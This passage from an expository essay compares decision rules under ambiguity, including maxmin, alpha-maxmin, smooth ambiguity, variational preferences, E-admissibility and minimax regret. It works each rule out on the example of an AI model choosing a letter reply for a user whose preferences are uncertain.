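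Maxmin in turn allows credal sets that are not the core of any capacity. One example, when there are no records, is the set of all distributions that fit the former colleague's remark that the user is at least as likely to want a formal reply as a friendly one. A bet that pays 1 if she wants a formal reply is worth 0, because she might be certain to want a brief one. A bet that pays 1 if she wants a brief or formal reply is worth 1/2, because in the worst case formal and friendly each have probability 1/2. The average of the two bets pays 1/2 if she wants a brief reply, 1 if formal and 0 if friendly, and it is also worth 1/2. The bets are comonotonic, so the Choquet rule would have to value the average at 1/4. Maxmin can value it higher because no single distribution is the worst for both bets.

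Combined with the records, the colleague's remark raises the minimum of λ to 1/3. The formal reply is then worth at least 4, and the assistant should send it. Without the records, maxmin assigns 0 to both the formal and the friendly reply, even though the formal one is at least as good under every distribution in the set. Maxmin uses each act's own worst case, so its values may not show that one act is at least as good as another under every distribution.

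### Mixing the worst case with the best

Maxmin can seem excessively cautious. Hill gives the example of an urn with black and white balls in a completely unknown proportion. If the credal set contains every proportion, a bet on black is worth less than the same bet on an urn known to contain one black ball and 99 white ones.

A simple way to soften the rule is to take the best case into account too. Alpha-maxmin, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951, gives each act the value

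α · (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) · (highest expected utility),

where α is between 0 and 1. The brief and plain replies keep their values of 3.33 and 3, since their expected utilities don't depend on the split. The formal and friendly replies are each worth 6.67 − 5.33α, which is more than 3.33 as long as α is below 0.625. An assistant that gives the worst case a weight of 0.6 should therefore send a formal or friendly reply, and one that gives it 0.65 should send a brief one.

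Below α = 0.5, the assistant also prefers the formal reply to the letter halfway between formal and friendly, which is worth 4 whatever α is. The rule therefore violates uncertainty aversion. Hill counts this as an advantage if it is reasonable to bet on an unknown urn with ten possible colours, as people tend to do.

The designer now has to supply α as well as the credal set, and the records contain no evidence about what α should be. A wide credal set with some optimism can lead to the same choices as a narrower one without it, so choosing α for the letter amounts to making up evidence about the split. A designer who sets α at 0.6 makes the assistant act as though formal and friendly replies each made up at least 27% of cases. She may have a good reason to want less caution, but she can't derive α = 0.6 from what the assistant knows.

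### The smooth model

Both maxmin and alpha-maxmin depend only on the ends of the range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that takes every distribution into account. It needs a second-order probability μ, which measures how likely each distribution is to be the right one, and an increasing function φ. An act's value is

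V(*f*) = Σ μ(*p*) · φ(EU*ₚ*(*f*)), summed over the distributions *p*,

where EU*ₚ*(*f*) is the expected utility of *f* under *p*. Applying φ in reverse turns the result back into an amount of utility.

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility with the average of the distributions. If φ is concave (it flattens as utility rises), a drop in expected utility under one distribution counts for more than an equal gain under another. The person then dislikes acts whose expected utility varies with the distribution.

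Suppose the assistant gives weight 1/2 to each of the two extreme splits, λ = 0 and λ = 2/3. The formal reply has an expected utility of 1.33 under the first and 6.67 under the second. If φ is a square root, the average of 1.155 and 2.582 is 1.868, and squaring it gives the formal reply a value of 3.49, which is higher than the brief reply's 3.33. If φ is a logarithm, which is more strongly curved, the formal reply's value is √(1.33 · 6.67) = 2.98. The assistant should then send the brief reply, and even the plain reply is slightly better than the formal one.

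Klibanoff and colleagues designed the smooth model to separate a person's beliefs from her attitude to ambiguity. They argue that in maxmin the credal set represents both. Hill cites a theorem that supports them. If two people have the same utility function and both use maxmin, one is more averse to ambiguity than the other exactly when her set contains the other's. Hill points out that mixing beliefs with attitudes is a problem for public decisions such as climate policy, where scientists are supposed to supply the facts and society the values. In the smooth model, scientists could supply μ and society φ.

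In 2010, Epstein challenged the separation with thought experiments based on Ellsberg's. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that the model handles them naturally and that they support it over maxmin.

A Bayesian will ask why φ should be curved at all, since a designer who trusts μ enough to use it can average the splits into a single distribution, with 1/3 on each hypothesis, and go back to expected utility. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the two kinds of probability rest on different information. Guessing that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed is a much less informed judgement than knowing that the chance of winning a lottery is 20%, and someone may want to be more careful with the guess. Hill objects that how much information supports a belief is a matter of belief, while φ is supposed to be a matter of taste.

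Part of this objection has an answer in the model, since μ does reflect how much the assistant knows. An assistant with years of records showing an even split would put all of μ on λ = 1/3, and the formal reply would be worth 4 whatever the shape of φ. The remaining dispute is over whether variation in an act's expected utility is a reason against it.

A more practical difficulty in the letter example is choosing μ, because this still means choosing a prior, now over the values of λ. The weights of 1/2 on the extreme splits suit a user who is known to be perfectly consistent, but the records don't show that she is. If μ is instead spread evenly over all values of λ, the formal reply has a value of 3.67 under the logarithm, and the assistant should send it instead of the brief one.

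Klibanoff and colleagues infer μ from a person's choices among bets on which distribution is right. They suggest replacing these with bets on ordinary events, such as which expert proves best informed. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the model from preferences among ordinary acts and studies a person who believes that data could reveal the true distribution. Neither approach helps much with uncertainty that no amount of feedback would resolve, because nobody could settle a bet on which of two reward functions is right if they predict all the same feedback.

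The designer also has to match φ to the utility scale. If she adds 10 to every utility and keeps the logarithm, the formal reply is worth 13.74 and the brief one 13.33, so the recommendation changes even though the letter hasn't. Klibanoff and colleagues avoid this by requiring φ to shift along with the scale. With an exponential function, φ(*x*) = −e^(−*ax*)/*a*, the choice doesn't depend on the zero point, so φ needs no adjustment. The formal reply is then worth 3.65 with *a* = 0.1, 2.59 with *a* = 0.5 and 1.47 with *a* = 5. As *a* grows, its value approaches 1.33, the maxmin value.

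### Every distribution at a price

Another way to soften maxmin is to allow distributions outside the credal set but charge for them. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterized the preferences of people who value an act at

V(*f*) = min [EU*ₚ*(*f*) + *c*(*p*)], taken over all distributions *p*.

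The penalty *c*(*p*) is never negative and is 0 for at least one distribution. Less plausible distributions have larger penalties, so an implausible distribution affects the value of an act only if the act does very badly under it. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is 0 for distributions in the credal set and infinite for all others.

A different special case, multiplier preferences, comes from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who wanted macroeconomic policies that still work if the model behind them is somewhat wrong. The decision maker has a best estimate *q*, and the cost of *p* is θ times its relative entropy from *q*:

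*c*(*p*) = θ · Σ *p*(*s*) · ln(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)).

Relative entropy is 0 if *p* equals *q* and increases as they move apart. A high θ expresses trust in the estimate, because it makes other distributions expensive. (Developers of language models use a similar penalty in training, to keep a model close to an earlier version.)

Suppose *q* is the even split and θ = 5. For the formal reply, the total is lowest when hypotheses 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of about 55%, 7.5% and 37%. The expected utility there is 1.49 and the penalty is 1.05, so the reply's value is 2.54. Repeating this for the other replies and other values of θ gives the following table.

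| θ | Brief | Formal or friendly | Plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite | 3.33 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 3.56 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 2.54 | 2.79 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 2.00 |

The choice changes from formal or friendly to plain at about θ = 6.8, and brief is never best. Like neo-additive capacities, the rule treats the whole estimate as uncertain, including the known third.

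For a table of utilities, multiplier preferences are in fact a form of expected utility. The minimum works out as

V(*f*) = −θ · ln Σ *q*(*s*) · e^(−*u*(*f*(*s*))/θ),

which ranks acts in the same order as the expected value of −e^(−*u*/θ) under *q*. The assistant therefore behaves like someone with a single prior and a more sharply curved utility function. It satisfies the sure-thing principle and can't make Ellsberg's choices. The rule may be a good way to guard against errors of every kind in an estimate, but it doesn't represent the specific gap in the records.

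The general form can do so if the designer gives an infinite penalty to every distribution that contradicts the known third and uses relative entropy as the penalty for the others. The even split is then a starting point for the unknown part only. The brief and plain replies keep their values of 3.33 and 3. The formal reply is worth 3.48 at θ = 10 and 3.03 at θ = 5, and the assistant should switch from formal to brief when θ falls below about 7.7.

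But the designer has to supply a penalty for every distribution, or at least an estimated distribution and a value of θ. Strzalecki showed how to measure the parameters of multiplier preferences from a person's choices. A designer could therefore base θ on how cautious a person actually is, but it would not reflect the evidence about what the user wants.

The penalty is in units of utility, so the best choice can depend on the size of the stakes. With the even split as *q* and θ = 5, the plain reply is best. If we halve all the utilities but leave θ at 5, the formal reply is worth 1.58 and the plain one 1.45, so the assistant should instead send a formal or friendly reply. Halving the utilities is the same as mixing each reply equally with a sure utility of 0, so the reversal violates certainty independence. It might still be reasonable for an assistant to take more risks with unimportant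 letters.

### Letting the stakes set the size of the set

A common objection to maxmin is that its choice depends entirely on the boundary of the credal set. If the assistant knows that formal and friendly replies each make up at least 26% of all cases, it should send one of them, but if the minimum is 24%, it should send a brief reply. The designer may have no idea which figure is right.

One far-fetched distribution can have an even larger effect. If the assistant adds (0, 1/3, 2/3) to its original credal set, the brief reply's lowest expected utility falls from 3.33 to 0. The formal reply's stays at 1.33 and the plain reply's at 3, so the assistant should now send the plain reply, however unlikely the records are to be wrong about the known third.

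Hill's proposal is to replace the single set with a nested series of sets. A small set expresses many precise judgements that the agent holds with little confidence, and a larger one expresses only those that it holds with more. The higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a judgement needs before it may play a part. A function *D* picks the set that suits the stakes, and the agent applies maxmin to that set:

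V(*f*) = min EU*ₚ*(*f*), taken over the distributions *p* in *D*(*f*).

Suppose the assistant suspects, based on typical business letters, that formal and friendly replies each make up at least 30% of cases. It is more confident of the known third, but not certain that the records belong to this user. Its designer might choose the following sets.

| Stakes | Judgements the assistant may use | Brief | Formal or friendly | Plain |
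| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | The known third and the 30% minimum | 3.33 | 3.73 | 3 |
| Medium | The known third | 3.33 | 1.33 | 3 |
| High | None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The values in each row are on the original scale so that they are easy to compare. The assistant should send a formal or friendly reply to a routine letter, a brief reply if more depends on the letter, and a plain reply if a mistake would be serious. The far-fetched distribution belongs only in the largest set, so it no longer affects ordinary letters.

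This answers the objection only in part, because the boundaries are still sharp and there are now several of them. If the 30% minimum were 24%, the assistant should send a brief reply even when the stakes are low. But an error in one boundary affects only decisions at that level of stakes, and the designer only has to rank judgements by confidence, whereas μ and *c* require a number for each distribution. The ranking can also follow the evidence fairly closely. For example, a count from the records deserves more confidence than an impression of how letters usually sound.

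The function *D*, by contrast, expresses how much confidence the designer wants before the assistant acts on a judgement. Hill regards this as a matter of taste and the series of sets as purely a matter of belief, so his rule separates taste from belief without a second-order probability. But the rule needs a measure of the stakes, which is easy to find for a bet of $100 or $10,000. For the letter, the stakes depend on how much the user minds getting the wrong reply, and the hypotheses may differ on that too.

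## Rules that leave options unranked, and minimax regret

The rules so far rank all the replies by giving each one a number. The records don't show how the unexplained cases divide, so part of that ranking has to come from something else, such as a cautious attitude or a penalty. The assistant could instead reject only the replies that its credal set gives it a reason to reject, and leave the rest unranked.

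### Three tests for rejecting an act

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares three tests of this kind:

- Interval dominance rejects an act if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some other act.
- Maximality rejects an act if some other act has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set.
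- E-admissibility rejects an act unless it is best under at least one distribution in the set.

All three rules reject the plain reply, because its expected utility is 3 under every split and the brief reply's is 3.33. The rules differ on the brief reply. Formal beats brief when λ, the probability that the user wants a formal reply, is above 1/4, and friendly beats brief when λ is below 5/12. Neither beats brief under every split, so brief is maximal. But under every split, the better of the two has an expected utility of at least 4 (both have exactly 4 at λ = 1/3), so brief is never the best reply and isn't E-admissible.

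Interval dominance and maximality give the same answer for these four replies, but they differ if we add a formal letter that misspells the client's name, with utilities of 0, 9 and 1. Its expected utility runs from 0.67 to 6, depending on the split, and the correct formal letter's runs from 1.33 to 6.67. Interval dominance keeps the misspelled letter because these ranges overlap, but maximality rejects it because the correct letter is better by 0.67 whatever the split.

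| Reply | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal, friendly | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Brief | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects |
| Misspelled formal | Keeps | Rejects | Rejects |
| Plain | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Troffaes proves that every E-admissible act is maximal and that every maximal act survives interval dominance. An act that maxmin selects is also maximal, because an act that did better under every distribution would have a higher minimum too. But the act maxmin selects need not be E-admissible, as the brief reply shows.

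With any of these tests, more evidence can only shrink the set of surviving acts from a given menu. If the assistant learned that formal replies make up at least 35% of all cases, formal would be the only reply left under maximality or E-admissibility. Maxmin usually selects a single act even when the chooser knows nothing. *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022) gives the main reason for preferring a set, which is that it will include the best act under the true distribution as long as that distribution is in the credal set.

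The looser tests can take less computation. With 1,000 candidate replies, interval dominance requires 2,000 bounds on expected utility, while maximality requires up to 999,000 pairwise comparisons. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter, since anything it rejects would also fail the stricter tests.

### Levi's objection to maxmin

The philosopher Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility in the 1970s, thinks it is a mistake to choose an act that no distribution recommends. Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, describes a tennis match between two players whose abilities a spectator knows nothing about. She has three options, with these utilities:

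| Option | Player 1 wins | Player 2 wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First bet | 55 | −45 |
| Second bet | −46 | 54 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 |

If player 1's chance of winning is *p*, the bets are worth 100*p* − 45 and 54 − 100*p*. Both are worth 4.5 at *p* = 0.495, so for every *p* at least one is worth 4.5 or more. Under maxmin, she still doesn't bet, because not betting is worth 0 and the bets' worst-case values are −45 and −46. Levi points out that she would bet if she knew the true chance, whatever it was. Similarly, an assistant that knew the true split would never send the brief reply.

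One can't defend the brief reply as the choice of someone who believes the worst and acts on it either, because no single belief about λ, however pessimistic, makes that reply best. Maxmin evaluates the formal reply as though λ were 0 and the friendly reply as though λ were 2/3, but λ can't have both values.

However, the point about what a better-informed person would do isn't enough. In Savage's omelet example, a cook who knew that the sixth egg was good would break it into the bowl, and one who knew it was rotten would throw it away. Neither would break it into a saucer first to check it, yet that is the right choice when the egg is good with probability 0.8. A defender of maxmin can argue that the assistant's brief reply is likewise the right choice under uncertainty, even if no one better informed would choose it.

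But the saucer is best under some probabilities for the egg, whereas brief isn't best under any possible split between formal and friendly. Any weighted average of the possible splits is another possible split, so no way of weighting them favours brief. Its only advantage is that its expected utility doesn't vary with the split. Bayesians and defenders of the smooth model disagree about whether such variation counts against an act.

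Ellsberg's urn doesn't settle this question in favour of maxmin, because Levi's theory also allows the usual choices there. Levi recommends first discarding every act that isn't E-admissible, then choosing the survivor with the best "security level", meaning its worst case. For the tennis match, this selects the first bet. In the urn, both bets in each pair are E-admissible. If the worst case means the worst composition of the urn, red is worth at least $33.33 and black $0, while "black or yellow" is worth at least $66.67 and "red or yellow" only $33.33. (If it means the worst colour of ball, every bet has a security level of $0 and the tie remains. Levi leaves the choice between these measures to the person's values.)

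Levi was criticising the version of maxmin held by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who thought the safe option in examples like this was "intuitively the best option". They also objected that Levi's theory makes choices inconsistent when the set of options changes. If the assistant can send only a brief or a formal reply, both are E-admissible and the brief one has the higher security level, so it should send the brief one. If a friendly reply is also available, the brief one is no longer E-admissible, and the assistant may send the formal one, which it rejected when there were only two options.

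This breaks the principle that an act you reject from a short menu should stay rejected when the menu grows, which Bradley calls contraction consistency in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. Levi answers that the principle makes sense only if choosing an act means judging it best. The assistant chose brief over formal on security because expected utility did not settle the choice, so it never concluded that brief was better.

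Bradley has a different objection, which applies to E-admissibility even without Levi's second step. E-admissibility allows brief when the only alternative is formal or the only alternative is friendly, but not when both are available. Bradley thinks an option allowed against each alternative alone should be allowed against both, and therefore prefers maximality, while admitting that it only rules out bad acts and doesn't endorse those it keeps. It isn't obvious that E-admissibility is wrong here, though, because under every split at least one of formal and friendly is better than brief, even though neither is better under all of them.

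The case against brief becomes stronger if the assistant can toss a coin. A fair toss between formal and friendly has an expected utility of 4 under every split, so maximality rejects brief as well. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility agree when the menu includes every random mixture of its acts. (This assumes that the credal set includes its boundary; Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the two can differ otherwise.)

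Levi doesn't rely on coin tosses, since they may not be available. Software can simulate one with almost no computation, but the assistant would have to commit itself to the result. Once the coin has landed on formal, the formal reply again has a lowest expected utility of 1.33, so an assistant following maxmin would send the brief one instead.

### Choosing among the survivors

The assistant still has to send a reply, and E-admissibility leaves two to choose from. It could pick one arbitrarily. Most reward-learning methods in effect do this when they select any member of the feasible set and optimise for it. Each such choice is defensible by itself, since the resulting policy is best under at least one hypothesis. But Lazzati and Metelli object that these methods don't estimate how much might be lost by the choice, so nobody can tell whether the policy is safe to use.

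The economist Truman Bewley's unanimity rule, from 1986, ranks one act above another only if every distribution in the credal set agrees. Hill notes that this rule satisfies the sure-thing principle but does not provide a complete ranking, whereas maxmin does the reverse. The unanimity rule satisfies the principle because a consequence that two acts share cancels out when we compare them under any one distribution, so it can't affect whether all the distributions agree. Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which the person keeps her current plan as the default unless an alternative is better under every distribution.

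For the letter, the choice then depends on the current plan. If the assistant normally sends a plain reply, it should switch to brief, the only reply that beats plain under every split. If it normally sends a formal reply, it should keep doing so. If the default is to send nothing, which has a utility of 0 under every split, all four replies are better, and the assistant again has to choose among those that maximality doesn't rule out.

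A default can also make the assistant turn down improvements. Suppose someone offers it two changes to the user's letter template, one after the other. The first adds 3 to the utility of her letters if she wants formal ones and subtracts 2 if she wants friendly ones. The second swaps these two effects, and neither change matters if she wants brief letters. Each change alone makes things worse under some splits, so the assistant refuses both. Accepting both would have added 1 if she wants formal or friendly letters, with no loss if she wants brief ones.

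Maxmin makes the same mistake if the assistant considers the offers separately. Non-Bayesian rules have trouble with series of decisions, and Hill lists the philosopher Adam Elga among those who use this to argue against every departure from single probabilities. An assistant that plans for both offers together avoids the loss in this example, but it has to know that the second offer is coming.

Another approach is to apply a second criterion to the remaining options, as Levi does. The drawback is that the second criterion may end up determining most choices, and the order of the steps matters. Maxmin selects brief from the maximal replies, but it produces a tie among the E-admissible ones, because formal and friendly both have a minimum of 1.33. The even split also ties them, at a value of 4. The evidence and the utilities treat the two replies symmetrically, so any criterion that uses only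 these must rank them equally.

The remaining option is to ask the user. This would take some of her time and cause a delay, but her answer could supply the missing information. In this example, nobody can reach her. Until somebody can, a random choice between formal and friendly at least avoids a hidden bias towards whichever the programmer happened to list first.

### Minimax regret

Regret measures what Lazzati and Metelli found missing from arbitrary choice, namely how much an act might cost compared with what was possible. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with feelings. The regret of an act *f* under hypothesis *s* is how far it falls short of the best act on the menu:

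R(*f*, *s*) = max *u*(*g*(*s*)) − *u*(*f*(*s*)), where the maximum is over all acts *g* on the menu.

In 1951, Savage proposed a rule for decisions without probabilities: choose the act with the lowest maximum regret. With a credal set, one can calculate each act's expected regret under every distribution in the set and choose the act whose highest expected regret is lowest.

| Reply | Regret if she wants brief | If formal | If friendly | Highest expected regret |
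| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Formal | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8.67 |
| Friendly | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8.67 |
| Plain | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The formal reply's expected regret is highest, at (10 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 8.67, when all the unexplained cases call for a friendly reply. The brief reply has the lowest maximum expected regret, so minimax regret selects it.

Maxmin gives the same choice, and for these utilities the two rules must always agree. The best reply has a utility of 10 under every hypothesis, so the expected regret of an act is always 10 minus its expected utility, and its highest expected regret is 10 minus its lowest expected utility. If the best utility differed between hypotheses, the rules could rank the replies differently. For example, adding a constant to every utility under one hypothesis leaves all the regrets unchanged but can change the maxmin choice.

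Bradley defines regret slightly differently, comparing an act's expected utility under each distribution with that of the best single act under the same distribution. The highest regrets are then 3.33 for brief, 3.67 for plain and 5.33 for formal and friendly. They are lower because Bradley's version compares the assistant with one that knows the split but not what the user wants this time, while the version in the table compares it with one that knows what she wants. If the credal set contains every distribution, the two versions give the same values.

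Levi's objection applies to both, since both select brief. But regret does better than maxmin in another of Bradley's examples, about a coin with a completely unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a small guaranteed sum, say a penny. Maxmin selects the second bet because of the guaranteed penny. Maximality and E-admissibility keep both bets, because the second is slightly better if the coin always lands tails or always lands heads. In Bradley's version of regret, the first bet falls short of the other by at most a penny and the second by up to about 69 pence, so the rule selects the first.

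### When an added option changes the choice

Regret depends on the best act available, so a new act can change the regrets of all the others. Suppose the assistant could also have a solicitor write the letter. This act has a utility of 14 if the user wants a formal reply and 0 if she wants a brief or friendly one.

| Reply | Highest expected regret, four replies | With the solicitor's letter | Lowest expected utility |
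| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 6.67 | 9.33 | 3.33 |
| Formal | 8.67 | 8.67 | 1.33 |
| Friendly | 8.67 | 11.33 | 1.33 |
| Plain | 7 | 9.67 | 3 |
| Solicitor's letter | not available | 10 | 0 |

The assistant should now send the formal reply instead of the brief one, even though the solicitor's letter has a higher regret than either and won't be sent. Adding the letter raises the brief reply's regret from 10 to 14 if the user wants a formal reply. The formal reply's highest regret stays the same because it occurs when she wants a friendly reply, and the letter doesn't affect those cases. Bradley's version of regret produces the same switch.

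This violates contraction consistency. E-admissibility without Levi's second step can't violate it, because enlarging the menu can rule out an act that was admissible but can't make an inadmissible act admissible. Once the solicitor's letter is available, the formal reply is no longer best under any split, so E-admissibility rules it out, while minimax regret now selects it. Maxmin gives each act a value that doesn't depend on the menu, and it still selects the brief reply.

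Nehring argues that a choice meant to be robust under ambiguity has to depend on its context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. This argument has some merit. If robustness means never falling far short of what was possible, then the choice has to depend on the available options, and the solicitor's letter does increase how far a brief reply could fall short.

Menu dependence is harder to accept when the menu is determined by arbitrary details of the software. An assistant might generate a few candidate replies at random and compare them. It could then choose a brief reply on one run and a formal one on the next, only because the second batch included another candidate that it didn't choose. Someone who wanted formal replies could also get them by adding suitable decoys to the candidates. The user's utilities for the brief and formal replies are the same in every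 case, and she may never learn which other replies the assistant considered.

A designer can avoid the problem by measuring regret against a fixed standard. Lazzati and Metelli do this for planning, where the loss of a policy is *J*\*(*r*) − *J*(π; *r*), its shortfall from the best possible policy in the environment. That standard doesn't depend on which policies the software examined, though it would change if the system gained a new tool. Letters have no equally natural standard, so the designer would have to decide how good the best formal reply could be. For this user, any figure above 13 leads the assistant to send a formal reply, while 10 leads it to send a brief one.

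## When the uncertain thing is a utility function

The designer has to place the best formal reply on the same scale as the utilities under the other hypotheses to decide how good it could be. Ellsberg's urn already has a common scale, because $100 is the same prize whichever ball is drawn. In the letter example, each hypothesis is a utility function with its own unit and zero point, and the common scale has so far been an assumption.

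Economists have studied a closely related case, in which a person is unsure of her own tastes. Some of their decision rules don't require the possible utility functions to be on a common scale.

### Several utility functions and no probabilities

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, dropped the assumption that a person can rank any two options and kept the other standard axioms of expected utility. They proved, for a broad class of prizes, that the person then ranks lotteries (gambles with known odds) by a set *U* of utility functions:

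*p* is at least as good as *q* exactly when EU(*p*; *u*) ≥ EU(*q*; *u*) for every *u* in *U*,

where EU(*p*; *u*) is the expected utility of lottery *p* calculated with *u*. If the functions disagree, she can't compare the two lotteries. This representation, expected multi-utility, is the mirror image of Bewley's unanimity rule, which has one utility function and many probability distributions.

An assistant can apply the same formula to its own ignorance by putting the three preference hypotheses into *U*. None of the four replies then ranks above another, because in any pair, each reply does better than the other under at least one hypothesis. But the assistant could also choose at random, sending a brief reply with probability 0.2, a formal one with probability 0.4 and a friendly one with probability 0.4. This lottery has expected utilities of 2, 4.8 and 4.8 under the three hypotheses,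 while the plain reply yields 1, 4 and 4. The lottery is better under all three, so the assistant can reject the plain reply without knowing how probable any hypothesis is.

It doesn't need a common scale for this either. If we double every utility under hypothesis 3, or add 6 to each, the lottery still beats the plain reply under that hypothesis. The drawback is that most options remain unranked.

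### Two ways of taking the worst case

A cautious person can complete such a ranking by looking at the worst evaluation. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, gave the conditions under which a person values a lottery at

V(*p*) = min EU(*p*; *u*), taken over all *u* in *U*.

He interprets this as the behavior of a conservative person who has no clear view of the outcomes, considers many expected utilities, and acts on the lowest. The rule is maxmin expected utility with a set of utility functions in place of a set of probability distributions.

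Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, compare sums of money instead. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good. With a set *W* of utility functions for money, all of them increasing, their rule values a lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent:

V(*p*) = inf *v*⁻¹(EU(*p*; *v*)), taken over all *v* in *W*.

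(The infimum, inf, is the minimum whenever a minimum exists.) In their example, a person thinks that an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth between $3,500 and $4,500 to her. She says she would pay at most $3,500 for it.

The two rules can disagree even when they use the same functions. Take *v*₁(*x*) = *x*/100 and *v*₂(*x*) = √*x*/10 for prizes from $0 to $100, and compare a sure $30 with a fair coin toss between $100 and nothing.

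| | Sure $30 | Coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility with *v*₁ | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Expected utility with *v*₂ | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Lowest expected utility | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Certainty equivalent with *v*₁ | $30 | $50 |
| Certainty equivalent with *v*₂ | $30 | $25 |
| Lowest certainty equivalent | $30 | $25 |

Maccheroni's rule selects the coin toss, and cautious expected utility selects the sure $30. Suppose we replace *v*₂ with 2*v*₂ − 1, which represents the same preferences and still gives $100 a utility of 1. The new function gives the sure $30 a utility of about 0.10 and the toss an expected utility of 0. Each is now the lowest expected utility for its option, so Maccheroni's rule switches to the sure $30. The certainty equivalents don't change, because they depend only on the preferences and not on which utility function represents them.

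Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead contrast their model with Maccheroni's by how each values a sure prize. In their model, a sure $30 is worth $30 whichever utility function the person uses, so she is cautious only about risky options. In Maccheroni's, even a sure prize has several evaluations, so his rule can't explain, and wasn't intended to explain, why people are especially attracted to certainty.

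That attraction shows up in a well-known pair of choices. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides every chance of winning in the first by four, so anyone who maximizes expected utility must rank both pairs the same way. With the utility functions −e^(−0.0002*x*) and *x*^0.8, the lowest certainty equivalent of the 80% chance is $2,904, which is less than the sure $3,000. In the second pair, the lowest certainty equivalent is $535 for the 20% chance and $530 for the 25% chance, so the 20% chance ranks higher.

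Under negative certainty independence, the main axiom behind the rule, a person who likes a lottery at least as much as a sure amount still does after both are mixed with any third lottery in the same proportion, whatever that proportion is. Mixing can therefore make the sure amount less attractive relative to the lottery, but not more.

Cautious expected utility also follows from incomplete preferences. Suppose a person ranks lotteries by expected multi-utility and always takes the sure sum when she can't compare it with a lottery. The only way to complete her ranking is then cautious expected utility with the same set of functions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that her behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a person who had complete preferences of this kind all along. So an assistant that sees a user choose the sure sum can't infer from that choice whether her preferences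 are incomplete.

The theorem is hard to apply to the letter because it relies on outcomes, such as sums of money, that every utility function ranks in the same order, and the three hypotheses rank the replies differently. A designer could measure each reply by how many minutes of her own time the user would give up to have it sent, but which reply has the higher minimum would then depend on the unit. Suppose an hour is worth £20 to the user under hypothesis 2 and £40 under hypothesis 3. One reply is worth 30 minutes under hypothesis 2 and 20 under hypothesis 3, and another is worth 25 minutes under both. The second reply has the higher minimum in minutes (25 against 20), but the first has the higher minimum in pounds (£10 against £8.33).

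### Units and levels

The rules from earlier sections calculate with utilities directly, so they have to assume something about how the scales of different hypotheses relate. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, set out the possible assumptions, which come from the theory of social welfare. Two of them matter here, and in terms of the letter they are:

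- **Unit comparisons.** We can say how much the gain from one reply to another under hypothesis 2 amounts to in terms of a gain under hypothesis 3.
- **Level comparisons.** We can say whether the user is better off with one reply under hypothesis 2 than with some reply under hypothesis 3.

If utility units are comparable across hypotheses, comparing levels requires only a common zero point. Expected utility requires comparable units but not a common zero point, because adding a constant to the utilities under one hypothesis changes every act's expected utility by the same amount.

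The Choquet integral and maxmin need both. Adding 6 to every utility under hypothesis 3 doesn't change what the user prefers if that hypothesis is true.

| Reply | Utilities after the shift | Even split | Choquet or maxmin value | Highest expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 10, 0, 6 | 5.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Formal | 0, 10, 8 | 6 | 5.33 | 8.67 |
| Friendly | 0, 2, 16 | 6 | 1.33 | 8.67 |
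| Plain | 1, 4, 10 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

With the even split, every reply gains 2, and the regrets don't change. But the Choquet choice moves from brief, which stays at 3.33, to formal, which rises from 1.33 to 5.33. The worst case for a formal reply used to be that all the unexplained cases call for a friendly one. A formal reply yielded 2 in that case and now yields 8. The friendly reply's Choquet value doesn't change, although the shift favoured the hypothesis under which that reply is best, because its worst case is hypothesis 2.

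The shift amounts to supposing that a user who likes friendly letters is easier to please, so that any reply leaves her 6 points better off. No reply the assistant could send changes those 6 points, and it will seldom have evidence about them, since comparing answers to one prompt can't reveal a constant added to all of them. One could still argue that the assistant should concentrate on the hypotheses under which she does badly, as a charity might give priority to the worst-off of several people, but these hypotheses are rival descriptions of one person.

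Multiplying is more serious than adding. If we double the utilities under hypothesis 3 instead, the results are:

| Reply | Utilities after doubling | Even split | Choquet or maxmin value | Highest expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 10, 0, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 13.33 |
| Formal | 0, 10, 4 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 14 |
| Friendly | 0, 2, 20 | 7.33 | 1.33 | 8.67 |
| Plain | 1, 4, 8 | 4.33 | 3 | 11 |

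Friendly alone now has the highest expected utility, and minimax regret now selects it instead of brief. The Choquet rule still selects brief, but it would select formal if we multiplied by slightly more than 2.5.

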